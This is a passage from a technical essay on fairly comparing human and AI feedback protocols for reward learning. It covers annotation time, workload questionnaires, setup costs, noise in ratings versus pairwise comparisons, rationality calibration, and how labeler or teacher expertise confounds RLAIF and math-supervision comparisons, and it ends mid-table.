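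After judging, the annotators in He and colleagues' study watched a replay of their session and explained their reasoning aloud, which took a further 309 seconds per item for harmlessness and 275 for helpfulness. Explaining took about five times as long as judging in this study but less than a tenth as long in the other, because ticking a reason while the text is on the screen is much quicker than talking through a recording. A paper that proposes "preferences with reasons" therefore needs to measure how long its own version takes.

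The rules for measuring time also matter. He and colleagues removed pauses of more than 30 seconds from the judgments but counted the full length of the spoken recordings. CH-Wang and colleagues dropped items with unusually long or short times. Both rules were meant to exclude breaks, but they can also remove time someone spent stuck on a hard item. A comparison should therefore apply the same rule to every arm and also report medians. In He and colleagues' data, the medians were 47 to 48 seconds for judgments and 210 to 281 seconds for explanations.

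He and colleagues used the explanations to help a language model predict how each annotator would judge new cases. Predictions based on judgments with spoken reasoning were right 50.5% of the time for harmlessness and 53.7% for helpfulness, compared with 48.9% and 50.1% for judgments alone. Both conditions used the same numbers of examples, but an explained example takes about six times as long to collect, so annotators could have provided about six plain examples in the time taken by each explained one. Overall, accuracy stopped improving much after four examples, so the extra plain ones might not have made up the difference, but only a comparison at equal time could show that. The researchers also logged mouse movements and clicks, which took no extra annotator time, and adding these logs made the predictions worse.

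### Hours, and whose hours they are

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to put different kinds of feedback on one scale. They trained agents to play nine video games from preferences, demonstrations, or both. To compare the human effort, they converted both kinds of feedback to time, at 750 preference labels an hour and 15 demonstration frames a second, the speed at which the recorded games had run.

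At that rate a label takes 4.8 seconds, including 3.3 seconds to watch the two clips. The largest set of preferences, 6,800 labels, takes about 9 hours. The recorded play ranges from 12 minutes for Breakout to 84 minutes for Q\*bert. The Q\*bert recordings contain five games, and 5 demonstrations can't be sensibly compared with 6,800 labels until both are measured in hours.

Ibarz and colleagues report that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance. The saving was larger in Q\*bert, where an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels (2.9 hours of human time in total) outperformed one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations (9.1 hours). In Montezuma's Revenge, preferences alone produced no progress, so no ratio of hours would describe the difference. In Enduro, the expert had played rather badly and the demonstrations made the agent worse.

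Most of these labeling hours never took place, because a script generated most of the preferences from the game's score and the researchers counted its answers at the human labeling rate. The demonstrations were real, but the player was an expert game tester, and the time calculated at 15 frames a second includes only the recorded games, not the player's practice or any discarded attempts.

Pay can account for some of this. On Q\*bert, 1.4 hours of demonstrations replaced about 7.6 hours of labeling, so the demonstrations are cheaper unless the expert's hourly pay is more than 5.4 times the labeler's. This threshold is more useful than the ratio of hours because readers can check it against local wages.

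Pay makes a poor main unit, though. Wages for the same work vary between countries and contracts, and payment often does not depend on the time spent. Ghosal and colleagues designed their user study to last about 45 minutes and paid participants at least $15 however long they took. We cannot use the cost per answer in such a study to work out which form of feedback took longer. In *Counting the Bandages*, an essay on measuring the time that AI saves, Lijo (2026) recommends recording money and minutes in separate columns, because the exchange rate between them depends on who is using the result.

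### Speed bought with errors

People can usually answer faster by being less careful, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. A protocol therefore has no single time per answer, and a team can change the time through its instructions, deadlines or payment by the item. Ghosal and colleagues, for example, told participants that they would be under time pressure when giving demonstrations, so the rationality coefficient estimated for demonstrations may partly reflect that pressure.

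Lijo borrows a simple curve for this trade-off from the theory of searching for lost objects. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes of checking is

1 − exp(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find one. With κ at 5 minutes, a checker finds 63% of errors in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15. Most of the benefit comes early, so someone who stops early looks very efficient on the clock. Whether real labelers follow this curve is an empirical question, but the general shape is plausible.

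The essay also gives a way to convert errors into time. Suppose a faster procedure saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks. Dividing 18 minutes by 0.03 errors gives 600 minutes per error, so the faster procedure is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

For yes/no feedback, the information formula from the first section can serve a similar purpose. Imagine labelers who take 30 seconds per comparison and get 10% wrong. When told to hurry, they take 15 seconds and get 20% wrong. Each careful answer carries at most 0.531 bits and each hurried one 0.278, or 1.06 bits a minute for careful work and 1.11 for hurried work. Hurrying doubles the number of labels per hour but yields only about 5% more information in that time. If hurried labelers also share a habit, such as picking the longer answer, even that gain is doubtful.

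Researchers should measure time and accuracy in the same sessions. Chen and colleagues did this with nurses, who marked 7.4 to 7.9 medical terms a minute and scored 0.81 to 0.83 for quality, whichever method chose the sentences, so neither method probably gained from nurses rushing.

### Mental workload

Two protocols can take the same number of minutes and leave people in quite different states. The usual way to measure this is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s, originally for aviation. People rate a task on six scales:

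- mental demand
- physical demand
- temporal demand, or how rushed the pace was
- performance, or how well they think they did
- effort
- frustration

The scales commonly run from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so that a high number always means a heavier load. Nurses used a version like this to rate drug pumps in *Bringing usability testing to the front lines*.

In the original method, people also pick the scale in each of the 15 possible pairs that contributes more to their idea of workload. Each scale is weighted in the overall score by how often they pick it. Many researchers skip this step and take a plain average, known as the raw TLX. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) reviewed 550 studies, 29 of which had compared the two methods. Depending on the study, the raw version was more sensitive, less sensitive or equally sensitive, "so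 it seems you can take your pick".

An overall workload score can be misleading when feedback protocols are compared. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, answering preference questions was far less physically demanding than moving the robot by hand, but the overall scores were much closer, at 17.4 and 24.2, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.205). Physical demand accounts for about two thirds of that difference, and without that scale the averages are 20.1 and 22.7. There is little sign that preference questions reduced mental effort much. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) cites an earlier warning that a combined score may hide what is causing the workload.

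Scores from different studies are rarely comparable. Hart notes that people adjust their ratings to whatever else they have just done, and that researchers often add, drop or redefine scales while keeping the questionnaire's name. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) uses five items, each rated from 1 to 7, and has no question about time pressure, so its scores can't be compared directly with the 17.4 above. There is also no agreed level at which workload becomes too high.

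Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, have more basic doubts. They cite a count of 68 definitions of mental workload in the literature. In their own experiment on a typical computer task, they found little evidence that the NASA-TLX agreed with a rival questionnaire, or that either was sensitive to the differences HCI researchers care about. They recommend using the NASA-TLX cautiously rather than abandoning it.

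The questionnaire also doesn't measure duration, so people can give the same ratings to ten minutes of work and to a whole afternoon. Multiplying the score by the minutes would not fix this, because the scales don't guarantee that 40 is twice the load of 20. The safest use is to have the same people rate both protocols under similar conditions and to compare the ratings scale by scale. Even that would add information that most studies lack. He and colleagues, for example, thought spoken reasoning was so tiring that they let annotators stop after any batch of ten, but they list a formal workload survey among the measurements they left out.

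### Fixed costs and the number of uses

The times so far are for answering one more item. Someone also has to write the instructions, build the interface and train the labelers, and these costs hardly depend on the number of items. If setting up a protocol takes F hours and each item takes v hours, the full cost per item over n items is

v + F/n

With few items the second term can be much larger than the first.

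Creating the list of reasons that labelers ticked in CH-Wang and colleagues' study is typical one-time setup work. The researchers ran a pilot in which three annotators marked passages in 100 answers and explained each mark in their own words. They then sorted the explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, and rebuilt the interface around these reasons. The 455 seconds do not include the time spent on this work.

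Suppose, for illustration, that the preparation took 50 hours. Annotating 277 answers two at a time takes about 17.5 hours with the full protocol and 16 with plain choices. Adding the 50 hours makes the full protocol take more than four times as long as plain choices, instead of 9% longer. Over 10,000 pairs of answers, the same 50 hours would raise the difference only from 9% to 13%.

A break-even point is again more informative than either ratio. Suppose the full protocol reaches some target with half as many pairs of answers as plain choices need. Each pair takes 419 seconds in the plain arm and 455 seconds under the full protocol. Replacing each plain pair with half a full-protocol pair, or 227.5 seconds of work, therefore saves 191.5 seconds. The fifty hours of preparation are 180,000 seconds, so the full protocol saves time overall if plain choices would have needed more than about 940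 pairs. A smaller project would take less time with plain choices, even though the full protocol gets more out of each pair.

The value of n depends on how far the preparation carries over. CH-Wang and colleagues expect that tasks such as tutoring or writing code would need new lists of reasons, so n should count only similar tasks. Training has to be repeated for each new labeler. In Chen and colleagues' study, each nurse had about 5 hours of scheduled training and practice (including breaks), plus a warm-up of 45 minutes to an hour before each method, and did 4 hours of labeling that counted. If the nurses had gone on labeling for months, training would have been a small share of their total time.

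Established protocols often seem to require less effort because someone else has already done the setup work. Ibarz and colleagues reused demonstrations from an earlier study, and most developers already have an interface for A/B choices. A developer deciding what to do next can reasonably ignore setup that is already done. But researchers claiming that one protocol is generally more efficient than another should count setup for both or for neither.

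## Measuring how noisy each kind of answer is

An hour of labeling is worth less if many of the answers are wrong, so comparing protocols fairly requires measuring errors as well as time. This applies even to ratings and comparisons, although one argument seems to make the measurement unnecessary. Someone who rates two answers 7 and 4 has also revealed which is better, so we can turn ratings into comparisons, but we can't turn comparisons back into ratings. Processing data never adds information (a theorem called the data processing inequality), so it seems that ratings must be at least as informative as comparisons.

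Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, reject this argument. The theorem concerns two versions of the same data, and a person asked to compare doesn't produce the same data as a person asked to rate. The theorem would apply only if people compared two items by first scoring each in their heads, with the same errors they would make when rating, and then reporting which score was higher. Shah and colleagues think people don't compare this way, and ran experiments to check.

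### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

They gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task had 100 workers, who were paid 20 cents each and randomly assigned either to enter numbers or to choose between items in pairs. The workers judged the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs, the distances between cities, the number of misspelled words in paragraphs, the pitch of piano notes, the quality of advertising taglines, and the relevance of image-search results.

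To compare errors, the researchers turned the numerical answers into choices by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, and counted a tie as half an error. Taglines and search results have no true score, so for these tasks "error" means how often workers disagreed.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) extended the theory in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* and reprinted the 2014 table with several figures changed. The table below gives the 2015 figures, with the 2014 ones in brackets where they differ. Times are medians for the whole task.

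| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, ratings | Time, comparisons | Time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% | 17% (18%) | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| City distances | 17% | 20% (46%) | 84 s | 144 s (305 s) |
| Misspelled words | 40% | 42% (46%) | 316 s (144 s) | 525 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 29% (31%) | 66 s | 134 s |
| Taglines | 44% (29%) | 42% (31%) | 251 s | 342 s |
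| Search relevance | 31% (22%) | 35% (27%) | 105 s | 185 s |

The most striking result in the 2014 paper was for city distances, where comparisons were wrong 17% of the time and ratings 46%. In the later version, the error rates are 17% for comparisons and 20% for ratings. With about 50 workers in each group giving about 15 answers each, chance could easily produce a three-point difference. For taglines, comparisons had fewer errors than ratings in the first version (29% against 31%) but more in the later one (44% against 42%). The text around the later table doesn't mention these changes. One possible clue to their cause is that 144 seconds is the time for comparing misspellings in the first version and for rating distances in the second, which looks like a copying error.

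The later figures still support the main argument. Comparisons had clearly fewer errors for circles and piano notes, which should not happen if people compare two items by first rating each one. But the figures are much weaker evidence that comparisons are less noisy in general, since four of the seven gaps are now four points or less and another favors ratings.

A second test pooled the answers of five randomly chosen workers from each group, estimated the true values from them, and repeated this 100 times. For city distances, the ranking based on comparisons had a Kendall correlation of 0.547 with the true ranking, while the one based on ratings had a correlation of 0.085. (Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.) Both versions of the paper give these figures. But a single rater who misorders 46% of pairs, the old error rate, would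 score about 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08, and one who misorders 20%, the new rate, would score about 0.6. The 0.085 therefore fits the old rate and is hard to reconcile with the new one, so I would not rely on this result until someone has recomputed it.

### From seconds per task to seconds per answer

Workers finished every comparison version faster, but the times in the table are for whole tasks, and the two versions may have contained different numbers of questions. For example, a worker gives ten answers when rating ten photographs one at a time, but five when comparing the same photographs in five separate pairs. The 2014 paper gives the number of items in each task but not the number of pairs.

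The pooled test can be used to set an upper limit on the time per comparison. Placing d items on one scale requires at least d − 1 different pairs to link them all. The researchers were able to run the test for city distances (16 items) and piano notes (10 items), so if every worker saw the same pairs, each answered at least 15 questions for distances and 9 for notes. On that assumption, comparisons took at most 5.6 seconds each for distances, against 9.0 for ratings, and at most 7.3 seconds for notes, against 13.4.

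The researchers left ages out of the test because the pairs did not connect all the photographs to one another. If they split the ten photographs into five pairs, each comparison took 6.2 seconds and each rating 7.0, so most of the apparent speed advantage came from asking fewer questions.

Recent timings also vary by task. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), five people took 25.3 seconds to rate an artwork and 13.9 to compare two. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference for image captions, where answers took about 10 seconds, much of it spent reading. It proposes that comparing saves more time when the judgment itself takes thought. That seems plausible, and it suggests that comparisons will save little time on long chatbot answers, where labelers spend most of their time reading.

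### How much noise a comparison can afford

A comparison carries at most one bit, so it has to be less noisy than a rating to make up for that. Shah and colleagues use two simple models to work out how much less. In the model for ratings, a person reports an item's true quality plus a random error from a bell curve with standard deviation σ_c. For comparisons, they use Thurstone's 1927 model, which behaves much like the Bradley-Terry rule. In it, a person perceives the difference in quality between two items, plus a random error with standard deviation σ_o, and picks whichever item seems better.

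Suppose labelers give n answers about d items, spread evenly over the items or pairs. The theorem concerns the average squared error per item that the best possible method of estimation would have in the worst case. For ratings, this equals

d·σ_c² / n

For comparisons, it lies between

0.0008·κ·d·σ_o² / n and (5/κ²)·d·σ_o² / n

where κ = Φ(2B/σ_o)·[1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)]. Here B is the largest quality any item can have, on a scale where the average is zero, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. κ is small when the best and worst items are so far apart that people almost never confuse them.

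d and n enter all these expressions in the same way, so whether ratings or comparisons are better depends on the noise and the spread of quality, not on the size of the project. A small pilot can therefore, in principle, be enough to choose between them for a large project.

The constants, however, are too loose to settle which kind of answer is better. If B = 1 and σ_o = 1, then Φ(2) is 0.977 and κ is 0.0222, so the lower bound is 0.000018·d/n and the upper bound is about 10,100·d/n. With 10 items and 1,000 answers, the error per item is between 0.00000018 and 101, while guessing zero for every item would give an error of at most 1. For the theorem to guarantee that comparisons are better, σ_c must be more than 100 times σ_o. For it to guarantee that ratings are better, σ_c must be less than about 0.004 times σ_o. Lee and Courtade later improved the lower bounds in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized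 Pairwise Comparisons*. In simulations with B and σ_o both set to 1, Shah and colleagues found that the multiplier on d/n was between 0 and 9 when the pairs were well chosen, which is a more practical guide than 10,100.

A standard large-sample calculation gives a rough multiplier, C, to use in place of the bounds. If all the pairs had the same gap in quality, and x is that gap divided by σ_o, then

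C = Φ(x)·[1 − Φ(x)] / (2·φ(x)²)

where φ is the height of the bell curve. C is 0.79 for near-ties, 1.1 when the gap equals the noise, 3.8 when it is twice the noise and 34 when it is three times the noise. Comparisons between items of very different quality are easy to get right, but for the same reason they say little about how different the items are.

### The same budget in seconds

The theorem gives both protocols the same number of answers. To give them the same amount of time, let T be the total number of seconds available and t the seconds each answer takes, so that n = T/t. The error per item becomes d·σ_c²·t_c / T for ratings and C·d·σ_o²·t_o / T for comparisons. T and d cancel, and comparisons are better when

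C·σ_o²·t_o < σ_c²·t_c

So the quantity that matters is the noise variance multiplied by the seconds per answer, with C as a correction for how far apart the items are. Halving either the time per answer or the variance halves this product, while halving the standard deviation quarters it.

The city-distance figures give a worked example if we pretend that all the pairs were equally difficult. Under the Thurstone model, a 17% error rate means that the gap was 0.95 times σ_o. When we turn two ratings into a comparison, both contribute noise, so the standard deviation of their difference is √2·σ_c. A 20% error rate therefore means that the gap was 0.84 times √2·σ_c. The gap is the same in both cases, so σ_o² = 1.56·σ_c². The journal version of the 2015 paper, *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, accounts for the √2 factor and concludes from the experiments that σ_o is typically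 below √2·σ_c, a weaker claim than the earlier one that it is below σ_c.

With C at 1.10 and times of 5.6 and 9.0 seconds, the left side of the inequality is 1.07 times the right side, so the two protocols are practically tied. Comparisons would do better if they took less than 5.3 seconds each, which is quite possible because 5.6 seconds is an upper limit.

If we use the 2014 figures of 46% and 305 seconds in the same calculation, comparisons are about 140 times as efficient as ratings, so a reader who used the first version of the table would have considered the question settled.

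### Fitting a separate beta for each form of feedback

Ghosal and colleagues recommend calibrating with people who are pursuing a known reward. This works for demonstrations as well as for ratings and comparisons, which are short answers to a question. For each form of feedback, the researchers choose the β that makes people's responses most probable.

In simulation, the researchers used a 10-by-10 grid whose squares had four colors, each worth a different amount. They tested demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. In an emergency stop, a person watches the robot's planned route and chooses where to halt it. For each kind of answer, the program fitted β to 20 answers, five for each of four known rewards, then tried to infer an unknown reward from five more. They compared the fitted β with a default of 1 and with the true value. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted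 value worked much better than the default and about as well as the true one.

Real people also make systematic mistakes, so the researchers simulated several. One group of demonstrators gave too much weight to immediate rewards and to the most intense moments. An agent using the default β lost 37% of the achievable improvement over random behavior, while one using the fitted β lost 11% and one with a perfect model of the bias lost 5%. Fitting β did not help with demonstrators who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. For that bias, the best β also varied more between rewards, so a value measured on calibration tasks would not carry over reliably to the real task.

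Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. Suppose the true reward favors A over B by one unit, and a careless labeler picks B. With β set to 1, the learner assigns this mistake a probability of 27% under the true reward, so the mistake is only modest evidence against that reward. Raising β to 5 lowers the probability to 0.7%, and a single mistake then nearly rules out the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability the learner assigns to a mistaken choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the labeler never errs, the true reward remains among the best explanations at any assumed β, and a low value only makes the learner less confident.

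A shared default of 1 can therefore be unfair even though both arms use it. The arm with the noisier people does worse because of their errors, and worse still because the learner gives their answers too much weight. When nobody can measure β, Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low. This is sensible for interpreting answers, but it has a drawback when software also chooses which questions to ask. In one simulation, the true β was 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations. A default of 1 for both made the software undervalue the comparisons, and correcting the values used to choose questions made a large difference.

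The seven people in the user study each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five rewards. To test one reward, the researchers fitted β on the other four. Fitting improved what the program learned from demonstrations, and helped most when the program could choose between the two forms. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The study is good evidence that fitting β helps when two forms differ in difficulty. But it is no evidence that demonstrations are usually the noisier form, because the researchers deliberately made them hard with slippery controls.

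### Mixing ratings and comparisons

A project can use more than one form of feedback. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) built a model that learns from both ratings and comparisons by treating each rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality. They used simulations to study how best to divide a fixed budget between the two.

When both kinds of answer cost the same and the program chose pairs at random, mixing brought no gain. All-ratings, all-comparisons and an even split recovered the scores about equally well, with a slight edge for comparisons. Mixing won after the researchers changed several conditions:

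- Errors about the best items counted far more than errors about the rest.
- Ratings came first, and the program used them to pick promising items to compare.
- A few items were much better or worse than the others.
- A comparison cost three or eight times as much as a rating.

In the most favorable case, with items in five known groups and a budget worth 100,000 ratings, a correlation weighted toward the top items rose from about 0.6 with ratings or comparisons alone to over 0.9 with a mix. The mix worked about equally well with anywhere from 10% to 90% of the budget spent on comparisons. Mixing helps because ratings, which use less of the budget, identify the items likely to be near the top, and comparisons then rank those items.

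That budget would cover 1,000 ratings of each of the 100 items, and Fageot and colleagues acknowledge that collecting several independent ratings of one item from the same person seems unrealistic. The cost ratios are also assumptions, and the Mechanical Turk timings point the opposite way. In the main experiments, an arm with no ratings had nothing to guide its choice of pairs, so part of the gain may come from choosing better pairs. Anyone planning to mix ratings and comparisons should measure the costs first and let the comparison-only arm choose its pairs adaptively too.

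### A pilot to measure noise

Shah and colleagues suggest collecting a few answers of each kind on items where the truth is known, and using them to choose a protocol. Such a pilot also needs some repeated items, and items that range in difficulty.

Dot-counting is a simple example. PrefLib's *Mechanical Turk Dots* contains rankings by about 800 people of four images with 200, 200 + i, 200 + 2i and 200 + 3i dots, where i is 3, 5, 7 or 9. The correct answer is certain, and a smaller i makes the task harder. Dots also suit more than one protocol. In *Enhancing Collective Estimates by Aggregating Cardinal and Ordinal Inputs*, Kemmer, Yoo and colleagues had people both rank such images and estimate the number of dots. But someone's accuracy with dots is weak evidence of their accuracy with legal advice or computer code. For those, a better source is real material in which an expert has planted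 a mistake, mixed in with ordinary items so that labelers don't treat it differently.

The number of known items depends on the precision required. To estimate an error rate e to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about

N = 1.96²·e·(1 − e) / 0.05²

independent answers. Estimating the difference between two arms to within five points takes twice as many in each arm.

| True error rate | Answers to estimate one rate | Answers per arm to estimate a difference |
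|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | 146 |
| 10% | 139 | 277 |
| 20% | 246 | 492 |
| 30% | 323 | 646 |
| 50% | 385 | 769 |

Answers from the same person aren't independent, because some people are more careful than others. If each person gives m answers, and a share ρ of the variation in errors comes from differences between people, the number of answers needed should be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)·ρ. With 20 answers each and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 2.9. Estimating an error rate of 10% then takes about 400 answers from 20 people, instead of the 139 answers from seven people that the simple formula gives. Recruiting more people and asking each fewer questions is usually a better use of the money.

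A margin of five percentage points is still fairly coarse. By the information formula from the first section, a yes/no answer carries up to 0.71 bits at a 5% error rate and 0.39 bits at 15%. If a pilot puts the error rate at 10%, give or take five points, the information per answer is uncertain by a factor of almost two, which is too much to support a claim that one protocol is 20% more efficient. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes four times as many answers.

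Repeated items help separate random errors from systematic ones. If someone answers a yes/no question wrongly at random with probability e, two answers to the same question will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). Suppose labelers get 20% of the known items wrong. If all of those errors were random, they would contradict themselves on 32% of repeats. If they do so on only 18%, some of the errors must be stable, and collecting more answers from the same people won't remove them. The repeats should be spaced far enough apart that people don't remember their first answer. Left and right should also be swapped, to catch anyone who favors one side. For ratings, half the variance of the difference between first and second scores estimates σ_c².

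Recording errors by difficulty shows whether the noise model is right. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a labeler who gets 10% wrong at one gap in quality should get only about 1% wrong at twice the gap. If the labeler still gets 8% wrong, most of the errors are probably misclicks or lapses of attention, and no single β will describe them. Mao, Procaccia and Chen found in large experiments on Mechanical Turk that noisy human votes can differ from what popular models predict. Automated judges can differ too. In *Elo-Evolve* (2026), where the judge appears to be a language model, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 64.4% as the gap grew from one step to three, then fell to 56.2% at four. The drop may be chance, since the last figure comes from only 53 pairs, but accuracy should have kept rising if the noise level were constant.

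People make more errors when the options are nearly tied, so the pilot and the main study also need a similar mix of easy and hard items in each arm.

### Tasks with no right answer

Nobody can plant known answers in much of the feedback developers want, because questions such as which of two poems is better have no right answer. Agreement between labelers, which Shah and colleagues used for taglines, is a natural substitute, but it measures something different from accuracy.

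If two people judge a question that has a right answer, and each errs independently with probability e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 77%, the top of the range in the language-model projects mentioned in the first section, would imply that each person is wrong 13% of the time. Agreement of 63%, the bottom of the range, would imply an error rate of about a quarter. In both cases, the two people disagree more often than either one errs. If the 44% for taglines is the share of pairs of workers who disagreed, that figure corresponds to an individual error rate of about 33% and is close to the 50% disagreement that coin tosses would produce.

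The formula also assumes that everyone is trying to find the same answer. In the art study, average agreement with other raters ranged from 0.256 to 0.760 depending on the person and the method. One rater agreed with the others far more when comparing than when rating (0.760 against 0.407), while some others agreed more when rating. With five raters judging a matter of taste, we can't tell from these figures which method is noisier.

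Repeated questions are more useful here, because a person's earlier answer is a fair test of their consistency even in matters of taste. Suppose people repeat their own choices 90% of the time but agree with each other only 70% of the time. With this much random error, people with the same tastes would still agree about 90% of the time, so most of the disagreement probably reflects real differences of opinion. A developer who treats it as noise will average away views that people hold.

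Measuring consistency and agreement can't reveal a bias that everyone shares. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares rubrics with preferences among lawyers, notes evidence that people's preferences can favor longer texts. Labelers who always picked the longer answer would agree perfectly with each other and never contradict themselves. A protocol can also raise agreement by making the question easier to answer by habit, without bringing the answers closer to what people care about.

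Some substitutes for truth exist. A researcher can damage a good answer in a way that almost anyone would object to, then count how often labelers prefer the damaged version. Researchers can also give people a goal to judge by, as in Ghosal and colleagues' calibration. This tests how well people express a preference when they don't have to decide what it should be. Third, people can reconsider a sample of their choices, with plenty of time and no knowledge of their first answers, while the researcher counts how often they change their minds. This comes closest to the definition of noise as a departure from considered judgment, but it costs more per item, and both arms of the comparison need the same reconsideration step.

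## Matching the expertise behind each protocol's labels

Labelers who know more make fewer errors, so a protocol can look less noisy only because better-qualified people supplied its labels. Expertise can also enter through an answer key, a worked solution, or whoever wrote the answers that labelers judge. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that use AI models as labelers, because researchers can swap one model for another and keep everything else the same.

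### A weak teacher and a strong critic

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model does the work of human labelers. The usual pipeline has two stages. A teacher model first writes example answers, and developers train a new model to imitate them. A critic model then picks the better answer in each of many pairs, and developers train the new model on those preferences.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that popular recipes used a weaker model to write example answers than to provide preferences. The answers in ShareGPT, a widely used dataset, came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while the preferences came from the stronger GPT-4. Because GPT-4 first contributed in the second stage, when the model was trained on preferences, its greater strength could partly explain improvements that developers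 would naturally credit to the preferences.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers had GPT-4 write answers to the same instructions, about 46,000 of them. Models in the two-stage pipeline imitated answers to 10% of the instructions and learned from preferences on the rest, while the imitation-only models imitated answers to all of them. The researchers tested the models on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a language model judge prefers a model's answers to 805 instructions over an older model's.

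| Who wrote the example answers | Imitation only | Imitation, then GPT-4's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | The baseline | Over 10 points above the baseline for most models |
| GPT-4 | As good as GPT-3.5's answers plus preferences, or better | Little or no better than imitating GPT-4 alone |

The pattern was similar when Anthropic's Claude replaced GPT-4. In the abstract, Sharma and colleagues attribute the gains from the preference stage "virtually entirely" to the weaker teacher, but later they say only that the gains "might be partially attributed" to it. The later wording fits the evidence better, because they never tried GPT-3.5 as a critic. If its preferences had also added ten points, the preference stage itself would explain some of the gains.

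GPT-4 also judged the test, using the same prompt it had used to pick the preferences. This should have favored the full pipeline, which trains models on the same preferences that decide the test, so it is surprising that imitation did as well. But GPT-4 may rate answers in its own style more highly, which would favor imitation. The critic and the evaluator were the same model throughout, so we can't tell how large either effect was, and a judge from outside the experiment would have helped.

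Sharma and colleagues use a toy problem with 100 possible answers to suggest a possible explanation. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher worked better than learning from correct preferences between the student's own answers, because few of those answers were good enough to reinforce. Something similar may have happened in the pipeline with GPT-3.5 as teacher, where GPT-4 chose between answers but didn't write any.

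The result may not carry over to human labelers. Writing a detailed answer is hard work, and people may lack the knowledge or incentive to do it well. Comparing answers is easier for people, but a language model may need more computation to compare two answers than to write one, since it has to read both first. Asking the critic to write the answers is therefore easy with GPT-4 but could fail badly with people.

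### Later results with weaker sources

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that learning from preferences worked clearly better than imitation when the answers came from models weaker than the student. Imitating the better answer in each pair lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while learning to prefer that answer over a worse one raised it to 64.5. A weak model's answers are poor examples to copy, but the difference between a weak answer and a weaker one still shows the student which way to improve.

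A larger experiment replaced the strong models in Tülu 3, an open recipe for training chatbots. The original recipe used answers from strong models and about $10,000 worth of judgments from GPT-4o, and its model averaged 63.0 on eleven benchmarks. The replacement used answers from two small models, always labeled the larger one's answer as better, and produced a model that averaged 63.4. When GPT-4o relabeled the same pairs, it preferred the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time, and the resulting model averaged 62.9. The more capable labeler therefore did not raise the average, though it helped on a test of truthfulness (62.4 against 57.7).

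Geng and colleagues also varied the strength of the source under both protocols. Imitation helped only when the source was stronger than the student, and it helped more as the source got stronger. Preference training helped even with weaker sources, but the benefit leveled off once the source was about as good as the student. Preference training with answers from a 3-billion-parameter model beat imitation of a 72-billion-parameter model.

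This result seems to contradict the earlier one, possibly because the students were different. Sharma and colleagues started with models that had no training in following instructions, while this student had already imitated strong answers, which may have left less for imitation to add. The preference arm also had a small advantage, because the researchers plotted the best of several preference datasets for each source (the better of two for the 3-billion-parameter source) but had only one imitation dataset.

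*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to search tasks. Imitating a weaker model's answers again made the student worse, while training on preferences between weak answers could improve it.

The expertise behind a preference label can also come from the answers being compared. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), which studies a common way of training directly on preferences, concludes that results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred answers. This is in some tension with the leveling off that Geng and colleagues found. Either way, two preference arms with identical labelers are unequal if one has better answers to choose from.

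Matching arms on a general measure of ability is not enough either. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), each teacher model supplied 8,100 successful runs on the same tasks, and teachers with higher benchmark scores sometimes produced worse students. A weaker teacher worked well in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), where its predictions were about six times closer to the student's than those of two other teachers. Swapping teachers can also make almost no difference, as in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), where the average score was 40.00 with one teacher and 40.30 with another.

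The effect can also depend on the task. In *What and When to Distill* (2026), the weaker of two judge models gave useful feedback on simulated household chores but much less useful feedback on online shopping. A fair comparison therefore needs to use the same feedback source for both protocols, on the task being studied.

### Steps and final answers in mathematics

Outcome supervision and process supervision of mathematical reasoning raise the same problem when people are involved. Outcome supervision gives the learner feedback on whether a solution's final answer is right, while process supervision gives feedback on which steps are right. The two best-known comparisons are *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023).

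| Experiment | Source of outcome labels | Source of process labels |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | A program with an answer key | Human-written solutions; annotators who saw a reference solution |
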